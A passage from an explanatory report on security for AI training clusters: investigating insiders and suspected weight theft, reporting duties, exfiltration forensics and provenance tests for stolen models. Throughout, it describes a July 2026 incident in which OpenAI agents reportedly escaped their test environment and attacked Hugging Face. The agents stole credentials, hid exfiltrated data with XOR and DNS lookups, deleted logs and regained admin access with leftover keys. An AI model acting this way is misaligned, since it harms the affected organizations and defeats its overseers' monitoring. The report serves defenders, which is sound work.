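The team should then limit knowledge of the investigation to a few people, since the suspect may be able to read the incident channel or have friends in the SOC. The group needs to include human resources and legal staff, who can advise on how far the company may search the employee's devices and messages, and help protect someone who turns out to be innocent. If the company decides to question the employee, it should suspend their access as the interview begins. Otherwise, the employee could delete evidence or copy more files afterward.

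Investigators should search existing network records after the first alert, without waiting for a second alert or a confession. Google lost about three weeks by accepting Linwei Ding's explanation before it searched the records it already held.

The suspect could also work for a contractor. Nelson and colleagues point out that outside security and cloud providers often have privileged access, and advise organizations to plan for a malicious insider at a provider or an intrusion into the provider's systems. An AI developer should know in advance how to revoke its security contractor's access and who would take over the contractor's work.

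### When responders cannot trust their own accounts

Responders' accounts are attractive to an intruder because they can read logs, disable alerts and run commands on many machines. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's monitoring sensors while staff were still responding to an alert. An intruder with access to a company's chat or email could follow the response live and move to another machine just before the team isolated the current one.

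The team therefore needs a way to communicate that does not depend on the company's login system, such as a separate messaging service on dedicated phones, with accounts created before any incident. AI can imitate a colleague's voice, so anyone who receives an urgent request by phone should call back on a number stored in advance. Destructive steps, such as wiping a node or deleting an account's files, should require two people, in case one of them is the intruder.

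The team also needs administrator accounts that nobody uses in ordinary work, with their credentials kept offline. In an emergency, staff can log in to these accounts from laptops with a newly installed operating system and replace everyone else's credentials. A fresh installation matters because an intruder who controls a responder's machine can record each new password as the responder types it.

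If the intruder controls the login system itself, changing passwords one by one is futile. Nelson and colleagues give redeploying the main authentication platform as an example of an emergency procedure worth writing down beforehand. Staff should also rehearse it, because a mistake could lock out the whole company during an incident.

### Duties to report

Under the frontier AI laws in California and New York, the theft of a model does not on its own require the developer to file a report.

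| Rules | When theft of weights must be reported | Deadline for the first report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | If it results in death or bodily injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that this has happened | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
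| EU code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach; no injury required | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of it | Applies to companies that have signed |

#### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury." The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

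If the developer discovers that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Read literally, this shorter deadline also applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A theft that had not yet hurt anyone would apparently fall outside it, even if the thief was about to use the model in an attack.

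A theft by the model itself might be reportable even if no one is injured. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, as recorded in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, under the same 24-hour rule as in California.

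The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm MoFo's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. These fines are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so they are unlikely to decide whether a company reports.

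A company's own promises may matter more. Both laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft would have to do so. Both laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, which limits what a company can say to reassure the public after a theft.

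California's definition is narrow enough that the state said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On November 18, the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let it order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations are not law, and a shutdown order to the developer would not stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

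Federal law could also replace the state rules. In September, US senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

#### The European Union

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a first report of a proven or reasonably likely breach within five days. They must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

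In the Saturday night example, if the team concluded on Sunday that weights had probably left, the first report would be due on Friday. The investigation might be far from finished by then, so the report would have to state what remained uncertain.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

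Other deadlines may apply. Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to check their contracts and the rules for each sector and location in which they and their customers operate. A theft that also exposed customers' personal data could trigger separate duties under privacy law. The legal team should list these requirements before an incident, since some deadlines are only a few days.

### After a confirmed loss

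Once a developer knows that someone has a working copy, it has to reconsider how dangerous the model is. Its earlier assessment probably relied on safeguards that the thief does not have to use, such as filters on questions and answers, limits on each account and bans for abusive users. The thief can also retrain the model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The developer should therefore test what the model can do without any of these protections, especially in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

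The danger also depends on who can run the copy. The full 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would take four eight-GPU servers. A version compressed to 500 gigabytes would fit on one such server. At the prices in the ShadowRay case, that server would rent for about $24 to $32 an hour, which many criminal groups could afford. A thief who took the weights but not the software that runs them would need more skill to use them, though the delay would probably be short if the model's design resembled published ones.

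The developer needs to tell governments and partners soon enough for them to prepare. Law enforcement and national cybersecurity agencies may be able to trace the thief, and they can warn likely targets. Cloud providers and model-sharing sites can search for the stolen files by their fingerprints, although a thief can change these by compressing or retraining the model. Any partner that holds an authorized copy should check its own systems, because the intruder may have used the same method there. If the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the developer could give defenders access to it so that they can find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them.

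A public announcement is hard to time. It may alert the thief or attract buyers for the stolen weights. But delaying it exposes people who could have protected themselves, and rumors may reach the press anyway. A developer could first brief governments and the most exposed partners privately, and set a date for the public statement so that the delay does not become indefinite.

Legal action can help if the thief is identifiable and within reach of a court. A judge can order a person or company to stop using the weights and hand over copies. In the United States, a company that sues for theft of trade secrets must show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret, so its access rules and logs become part of the case. Prosecution is slow, even when the thief is an employee living in the United States, as Ding was. A jury convicted him almost three years after the copying ended, according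 to the prosecutors' dates. Against a foreign intelligence service, a lawsuit or indictment may put the accusation on record but is unlikely to recover the weights.

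## Forensics: establishing whether weights left

If a response team cannot tell whether the intruder took a usable copy of the weights, investigators have to determine this from whatever evidence remains. Their conclusion affects whom the developer warns and which reporting deadlines apply.

### Accessible, read or exfiltrated

Weights were accessible if the intruder controlled an account or machine that could have read them. Investigators establish this from the permissions, mounted file systems and stolen credentials as they stood during the intrusion, without needing a record of what the intruder did.

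Weights were read if a program under the intruder's control loaded their contents. The best evidence is a file access record and a byte count close to the file's size. A record that the program opened the file is weaker evidence, because the program may have read only the beginning.

Weights left if enough data to rebuild them crossed the boundary of the environment. A large outbound transfer soon after a read of the same size is evidence that this happened, and a copy found outside the environment proves it.

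An intruder who had access to the weight files may not have read them, and even a confirmed read does not prove exfiltration. Exfiltration is also possible without a file read, since an intruder can copy the weights from an inference server's memory.

No weights are known to have been stolen in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, but it produced examples of all three findings with other data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents obtained permission to change source code, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped. The agents also read an internal database. OpenAI reports that they downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded those to a public dataset.

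The strongest evidence that files left came from the repositories that received them. During the incident, a security company's monitoring found two public repositories where the agents were storing material. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes 547 objects in them, of which the company retrieved 510. The retrieved objects included stolen files with their contents largely intact, which is direct evidence that those files got out and doesn't depend on inference from traffic records.

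### What missing evidence proves

After an intrusion, a company may announce that it has found no evidence of theft. Investigators may have searched complete records and found no transfer, or they may have had few records to search. Concluding that nothing was taken because the logs show no transfer depends on four premises.

**Logs can rule out exfiltration only if they cover every way out.** Hugging Face used network flow logs to rule out bulk extraction from its internal database, according to noze. Dubach points out that this finding applies only to the nodes the company examined. The agents also sent data out in domain name lookups, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an investigation by outside researchers. Each lookup can carry a little data in the name being looked up. The agents also connected an outside machine to Hugging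 Face's VPN. Flow logs from the database are little evidence of whether files left by these routes.

**Logs may have been altered or deleted.** *Swarm traces* documents agents trying to delete traces of their work. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) examined separate activity by OpenAI agents that targeted the Australian government and other organizations. Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. The investigators had worked for only 48 hours, using only public information. The affected organizations' own logs might settle the question.

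**The logs must go back far enough.** If the oldest surviving record already shows signs of the intruder, investigators cannot tell when the intrusion began. Ninety days of clean traffic records cannot show whether weights were transferred four months ago. Investigators should therefore look for a period before the first suspicious event in which the same accounts and machines behaved normally.

Analysts might not recognize a transfer of weights in the logs. At Hugging Face, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the agents had collected. The rest were also there, but the agents had encoded them.

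A rough calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Let p be the probability of theft before anyone checks the logs, and d the probability that the logs would have revealed a theft. If they reveal nothing, the probability of theft falls to

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d).

Suppose p is 30% and each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. If any one false premise would hide the theft, d is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The probability of theft then falls only from 30% to 13%. To bring it below 1%, investigators would need to be about 99.4% sure of each premise. The calculation also understates the probability of theft if the intruder knew which machines lacked logging, because they would have chosen a route through those machines.

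### Evidence that disappears

Routine cluster operations destroy evidence. A diskless node keeps its operating system and temporary files in memory, so a restart erases traces that would have survived on an office computer. When a job ends, the scheduler may stop leftover programs, empty temporary directories and reset the GPUs. Deleting a container also deletes any files written inside it. Kubernetes records recent events separately from its audit log, but by default it discards them after an hour.

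Files on scratch storage last longer, but they are hard to recover after a purge because their pieces are scattered over many servers and other jobs soon reuse the space.

The intruder's machines may be just as short-lived. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from a succession of temporary environments, each with a new identity and a random machine name, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). A list of suspicious machine names could therefore go out of date quickly.

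Responders also destroy evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised clusters from scratch. OpenAI reimaged compromised nodes, but it preserved its package server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5.

The team should copy any evidence an intruder could use, such as signing keys or attack code, to a protected store and then remove the original. On July 19, agents running a different model found signing keys and code for forging credentials that the earlier attack had left in OpenAI's package server, and used them to become administrators again.

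#### What to collect first

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2002, advises investigators to start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. The table applies this rule to a suspicious GPU node that is still running.

| Order | Evidence | What would erase it | What it might establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main memory, running programs and open connections | A restart or the end of the program | Where data was going; encryption keys |
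| 2 | GPU memory | The end of the program | Which model the program had loaded |
| 3 | Files in containers and temporary directories | Deletion of the container; on a diskless node, a restart | The intruder's tools; pieces of a checkpoint awaiting transfer |
| 4 | Local disks and scratch storage | Reimaging or a purge | Compressed or encrypted copies |
| 5 | Central logs, job records and backups | The end of the retention period | The sequence of events |

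While one person copies the server's memory, another should export short-lived counters kept outside the node, such as Lustre's job statistics, because these may expire before the copy finishes if the server is large.

#### What GPU memory can reveal

A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold 640 gigabytes of data that an ordinary memory copy would miss. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint utility can suspend a running program and move its GPU data into the server's main memory, where standard tools can save it. Main memory needs enough free space for the data, and the transfer may overwrite older traces there, which is why main memory comes first in the table.

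Investigators should not count on recovering a model from GPU memory after the program that loaded it ends. The memory then becomes available to other programs, and the driver normally clears it before they can use it.

Finding weights in GPU memory shows that a program loaded them, which is normal if the job was supposed to run that model. Finding a different model, or a partly compressed copy, would be much more suspicious, but neither would prove that anything left the cluster.

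### An upper limit from byte counts

Investigators who cannot tell what data left may still be able to calculate how much could have left. They add up the outbound traffic at every exit during the intrusion and subtract the transfers they can explain. The remainder is the most an intruder could have taken by those routes.

Suppose an intruder spent six days on a node that could read a 2-terabyte checkpoint, and the center was not logging file opens.

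| Exit | Total sent | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proxy | 40 GB | 28 GB | 12 GB |
| Login nodes | 95 GB | 60 GB | 35 GB |
| Management VPN | 22 GB | 15 GB | 7 GB |
| Domain name and time services | 3 GB | 0 GB | 3 GB |
| Data transfer nodes | 60,000 GB | 59,940 GB | 60 GB |
| All exits | 60,160 GB | 60,043 GB | 117 GB |

The unexplained 117 gigabytes are about 6% of the original checkpoint and less than the 144 gigabytes the model would take up at 1.15 bits per parameter.

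However, an error of only 0.5% in measuring the traffic from the data transfer nodes would be 300 gigabytes. The limit would then be 417 gigabytes, which would still rule out a copy at four bits per parameter (500 gigabytes) but not the 144-gigabyte one. Such errors arise easily, since a router's counter can include packet headers while the transfer program's log counts only the file.

If the center can show that neither the compromised node nor the checkpoint directory was reachable from the data transfer nodes, it can exclude that exit, and the limit falls to 57 gigabytes. Keeping weights away from the busiest exit therefore makes theft harder and also makes a later investigation easier.

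The limit holds only if the list of exits is complete and the intruder could not alter the counters. Investigators also have to check the contents of the explained transfers, because a thief could hide weights in a scheduled backup. Someone could also have carried a drive out of the building or stolen a copy from another site. Even if the limit rules out theft of the full model, 57 gigabytes is enough to hold passwords, source code or a small adapter, and losing these could be serious.

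A public platform such as Hugging Face sends out so much data that a limit based on its total traffic would be useless. Investigators in such cases do better to measure close to the valuable files, as Hugging Face did with its database. On a cluster, they could use the storage servers' counters. If those servers sent only 40 gigabytes to all the compromised machines combined, the intruder could not have read a complete 2-terabyte checkpoint through those machines.

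### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

The best-documented reconstruction of an AI-driven intrusion, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, covers 17,613 actions in nine phases. The company grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters and matched the agents' logs from the Modal container with commands and with records from its own systems.

Language models then worked through the full log. They built a timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity.

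According to noze, the commercial models that refused to help with this work were Claude Opus and Fable. A request to decode a working exploit looks much the same from an investigator as from an attacker. Hugging Face advises defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own machines. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

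Hugging Face instead used a downloadable model, a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which was most useful for working out how the agents had hidden their data. The agents had compressed the data, cut it into pieces and scrambled it with XOR, which anyone with the key can reverse. Searching such data for text that looks like a password finds nothing. According to ZenML, the key had leaked into the logs, and Hugging Face used it to find about four times as many secrets as before.

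Investigators can check this kind of decoding because the agents' messages included checksums, short numbers calculated from the contents. A wrongly decoded message would normally not match its checksum. There is no such test for a model's judgment that some action was a decoy, so a person has to compare that judgment with other records.

#### What the reconstruction left open

The count of 17,613 actions is a minimum because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs and deciphered most, but not all, of their encoded data, according to its summary in Schneier on Security. Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reports, so the count measures activity rather than damage. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys.

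More evidence remained on the public internet for over two months. In September, Swarm traces followed chains of shortened web links and decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had left there. Hugging Face did not know about this list of links, but it said the contents duplicated material it already had. The 80,000 pieces are therefore not a count of actions it missed, but the case shows that a careful investigation can overlook a large, public collection of evidence.

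Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from its own records, and the agents' purpose is inferred from their actions. On July 30, Hugging Face softened its description of the five customer datasets the agents had accessed, from answer keys to files with an apparent connection to the tests. Dubach considers dated corrections like this one good practice because they preserve a record of what investigators knew at each stage.

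### Recognizing a stolen model later

If the logs are inconclusive about whether weights left, investigators may still find out by examining a suspicious model that appears months later. Compressing or retraining a stolen model changes its file fingerprints, so investigators need tests that compare the models themselves.

#### Tests that need the suspect's weights

Training begins with random numbers, and some of that randomness survives in the finished model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this to test whether two models had separate origins. The units in a layer could be arranged in any order without changing what the model does, so if two models started from different random numbers, there is no particular reason for unit 57 in one to resemble unit 57 in the other.

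The test measures how closely the units match in their actual order, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures again each time. If the actual order matches better than all 999 shuffles, the p-value, which is the probability of a match this good if the models are unrelated, is 1 in 1,000. The method correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of models, and it still worked after long further training.

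A thief could defeat this test by reordering the units. The researchers therefore developed a second test, which first works out which units correspond. It withstood reordering and even the retraining of individual layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact p-value.

*AWM* (2025) presents another method that compares weights. It separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without error, including pairs in which one model had received up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. With only 90 unrelated pairs, a perfect score is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3%.

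A similarity score means little unless we know how often unrelated models score as high. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and accused Huawei of copying. Huawei denied it. The correlation does not mean there is a 92.7% probability that Huawei copied Qwen.

#### Tests that use only the suspect's answers

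A thief can offer the model as an online service without revealing its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model is derived from another by comparing their answers with those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. Because 5–10% of reported matches were wrong, a match is enough to justify an investigation but not to support an accusation alone.

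Models also tend to remember best what they saw last in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether a suspect model favored text from late in the owner's training run. The test covered more than 40 retrained versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of producing as strong a result. The test works only if the developer shuffled its training data randomly and recorded the order.

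An owner can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. A match is easy to explain to a court, but a determined thief may be able to remove or suppress the fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Surviving ordinary retraining is therefore weak evidence that a fingerprint would survive deliberate evasion.

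Two models may give similar answers because one was distilled from the other rather than because its weights were stolen. Comparing their weights can help distinguish the two cases, because a distilled model normally starts from its own random weights. A court might order a company to provide its weights for this comparison.

A match would establish that someone else has a model derived from the owner's, but not how they got it. Comparing that model with the owner's successive checkpoints might narrow down when the thief made the copy. If the thief uses the model only in private, investigators have nothing to test.

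## Standards, tools and staffing for cluster security

Whether a developer can use any of these methods depends on how mature the field of cluster security is. A mature field has a written standard that auditors can check compliance against, tools built for the setting, independent measurements of how well those tools work, and enough trained people to run them. Security for AI training clusters has advanced furthest on standards and least on measurement.

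### Written standards

NIST's first publication on cluster security, SP 800-223, gave the field a shared vocabulary by dividing clusters into access, management, computing and storage zones. Guo and colleagues call it a conceptual guide rather than a checklist, so nobody can certify a cluster against it.

The checklist came later, in the *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234), which NIST released in final form on May 4, 2026. An overlay adapts an existing list of security controls to a particular setting. This one starts from NIST's "moderate" baseline of 287 controls and adapts 60 controls to clusters.

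In their draft, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) rank the management zone first for logging, the access zone second, and storage and computing last. They advise centers to remove the many duplicate entries that parallel jobs produce, and they allow centers to log fewer kinds of event if the risk is tolerable. Cutting records of administrators' actions may be riskier than cutting others. Staff also need an early warning when logging fails, especially on clusters with diskless nodes, which cannot keep records while the central service is down.

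The draft warns that large data flows can overwhelm ordinary network monitoring tools and suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic instead. It also says that scanning one of several identical nodes for vulnerabilities may be enough. That scan would find a flaw the nodes share, but not a program an intruder had planted on one of the others.

The logging order suits a research center, because an intruder who controls the management zone may be able to reach everything else, but it suits an AI developer less well. The most direct evidence that someone opened a checkpoint comes from the storage zone, and a developer that followed the order might not collect those records. In the earlier estimate for 4,000 nodes, file records took up 173 gigabytes a day, which is small enough that a developer could log its checkpoint directories fully.

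The draft gives no cluster-specific guidance for any of its 13 incident response controls. Its choice of the moderate baseline is also debatable. NIST intends that baseline for systems where a breach would do serious but not severe harm, and the Foundation for American Innovation recommends that AI data centers start from the high-impact baseline.

NIST is now working on AI data centers specifically. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft, gives the management zone a larger monitoring role than it has in a research cluster and assigns much of that work to a SOC. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring who uses data and models and how processes communicate. They also note that hardware in a data center of this size fails daily, sometimes hourly, which makes anomalies harder to recognize. The draft sets no alert thresholds or required log fields, and they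 acknowledge that AI data center security lacks established standards.

### Standards for the highest security levels

RAND's SL5 is the security level meant to stop the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

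The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. It therefore has no section on audit logging or incident response, and later versions will draw on existing government baselines for many other controls. Monitoring appears mainly in the program against insider threats, which ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits for staff with the least sensitive access to intensive monitoring of activity on restricted systems for those with the most sensitive access.

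The design would still make a SOC's work easier. The weights would stay in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code could run in the enclaves, so an unfamiliar program would be a reason for alarm, as it isn't on an ordinary cluster. Experiments written by AI models would run elsewhere on the network, where unfamiliar code would remain normal. This version also leaves out measures specific to misaligned AI models, which matters more now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of their test environment.

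RAND's July 2026 report on research ideas defines a separate set of five levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect an organization to first protect its weights to an appropriate level, then add measures such as an insider-threat program from the third level up. A SOC can do less to protect ideas than weights, because limits on traffic can't stop someone from passing on an idea in a brief conversation. The report therefore relies mainly on compartmentalization, which reduces the number of people and machines that hold a complete idea and gives the SOC fewer places to monitor.

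### Tools for GPU nodes

Guo and colleagues explain that many office security tools work poorly on clusters because they are designed for stand-alone machines. Some stop working when a node uses remote storage. Installing forensic software on every node would be unreasonable. Security teams therefore write their own tools, which can introduce new flaws.

Several tools for GPU nodes now exist, but the evidence for them varies.

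| Tool | Availability | Who has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF agents such as Falco and Tetragon | Open source | Researchers have measured the cost of similar agents, but not during a synchronized job on thousands of nodes |
| AEGIS, which compares each job with a profile | Research prototype | Its designers, partly in simulation |
| Argus, which runs on a DPU | Commercial product | The claims about its speed and lack of performance cost come from NVIDIA alone |
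| Endpoint detection for GPUs | In development | The case for it comes from an employee of the company developing it |
| Classifiers that identify workloads | Research prototypes | Their designers, on machines with at most eight GPUs |

#### Catalogs of attack techniques

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains two catalogs that SOCs use to check which attacks their rules would detect. ATT&CK lists techniques that intruders have used against computer systems in general, and ATLAS lists attacks on AI systems. Parts of both apply to clusters. ATT&CK covers stolen SSH keys, hijacked computing power and the Kobalos malware, and ATLAS includes ShadowRay as a case study.

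The catalogs give less coverage to the parts that distinguish a cluster from an office network. ATT&CK has an entry for malicious jobs in container systems such as Kubernetes, but neither catalog appears to have a technique specific to Slurm, RDMA or data left in GPU memory. A SOC could have a rule for every listed technique and still miss an intruder copying a checkpoint between nodes over RDMA.

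MITRE has also published *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide to choosing security controls. It focuses on the risks that adding AI brings to an organization's systems, which is a different problem from protecting the cluster that trained the model.

### Independent measurement

Most public data on attacks comes from settings other than AI clusters. The Los Alamos login records come from an office network, and a red team carried out the attacks in them. MIT's labeled jobs come from a GPU cluster, but the labels identify neural network designs, not attacks. NCSA's AICyberLake should help fill this gap, but data on attempts to break in from outside reveals little about how an intruder would copy model weights once inside.

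Published results of red-team exercises are also scarce. Dropbox's red team tested Hopper with only one attack, and Hacktron's test at OpenAI measured how well the company kept intruders out, not how quickly its SOC would detect them. No AI developer appears to have published how often its SOC catches a staged theft of weights.

A few successful exercises would not show that a SOC reliably detects the theft of model weights. A SOC that misses 14% of thefts would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 that its red team stages, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 staged thefts in a row. The staged thefts would also need to resemble real ones, which is hard to check because no theft of frontier weights is publicly known.

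### People and money

Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes five to six people. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and the rest cover holidays, illness and training. Covering only office hours is not enough, since intrusions can peak outside them, as the one at Hugging Face did on a Saturday.

Six analysts cost $1.2 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. That is 0.6% of the cost of a $200 million training run, but a public research center would find it harder to afford. The Fugaku supercomputer costs roughly 14 billion yen a year, of which about 13 billion goes to power and other running costs. That leaves about 1 billion yen, or about $6 million, and six analysts would take about a fifth of it.

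One analyst per shift may also be too few. At NCSA, more than 1,500 alerts a day remained for each team member after automatic handling. There appears to be no public survey of how many people monitor AI training clusters, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies are better staffed.

The strictest standards would require still more staff. The SL5 draft requires at least two people with the highest internal clearance to be present whenever anyone works in a protected area. A facility working around the clock would need 10 to 12 such people to meet this rule alone.

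### What AI companies have published

AI companies have published three kinds of statement about monitoring: targets, descriptions of their own practice and reviews by outsiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly sets targets. It recommends security levels based on RAND's for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, but outsiders cannot learn from a recommended level what Google's clusters record or who checks the alerts.

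Anthropic has described its practice in more detail, including egress caps and honeypots, but these are the company's own statements, and it has redacted some of the caveats. OpenAI published its most detailed account after the July 2026 incident. The company's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is specific enough for an auditor to test, but its wider monitoring of agents was still in progress at publication. The outside analysis that OpenAI commissioned covered only one week of the incident.

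Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft says that its contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so their participation does not commit either company to following it.

Companies can also hire auditors to check them against general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 ("SOC" does not stand for "security operations center" here). The Foundation for American Innovation found that these standards were not written for AI training and that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access to checkpoints. A company could therefore pass such an audit without showing that it would notice someone copying its weights. No developer appears to have published an audit of how well it detects intruders on its training clusters.

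### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

Some security specialists would object that clusters need better discipline more than they need special tools, and that ordinary security practice, fully applied, would have stopped most known intrusions. The cases give this view considerable support.

| Case | Most relevant ordinary measure | Would it probably have prevented the case? |
|---|---|---|
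| Stakkato | Multi-factor authentication and prompt updates | Yes, at most sites |
| European centers, 2020 | Multi-factor authentication and prompt updates | Yes |
| ShadowRay | Keeping Ray clusters off the public internet | Yes |
| Fugaku | Separating public services from the management network | Yes |
| Linwei Ding | Regular reviews of network records | No, but they could have exposed the copying sooner |
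| Hacktron's test at OpenAI | Prompt updates | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Replacing exposed credentials and responding at weekends | Only partly, since the agents also exploited software flaws |
| Kobalos and the University of Tokyo | Unknown | Unknown, because the way in is unknown |

Ordinary measures would probably have prevented four of the seven intrusions with a known entry method. But this sample favors the objection, because it includes only discovered intrusions, and intruders who can defeat ordinary defenses are probably also better at staying hidden.

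Clusters also often cannot meet the "fully applied" condition. According to Guo and colleagues, a list of approved programs may be impractical where users write their own software, and long jobs can delay updates beyond the usual deadline. Centers often set no time limit after which users must log in again. A user who has passed multi-factor authentication once may also move between nodes without repeating it, and so might an intruder who takes over the session.

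Most of these exceptions apply to the nodes where researchers run their own programs. They are harder to justify for public web pages, login systems and management networks, where much ordinary security works as well as it does in an office and where intruders have often entered. A developer with a limited budget should secure those first and pay for someone to be on duty at weekends. It should also turn on access logging for its checkpoints before it buys any GPU-specific product, because ordinary defenses may never detect an employee who misuses valid access.
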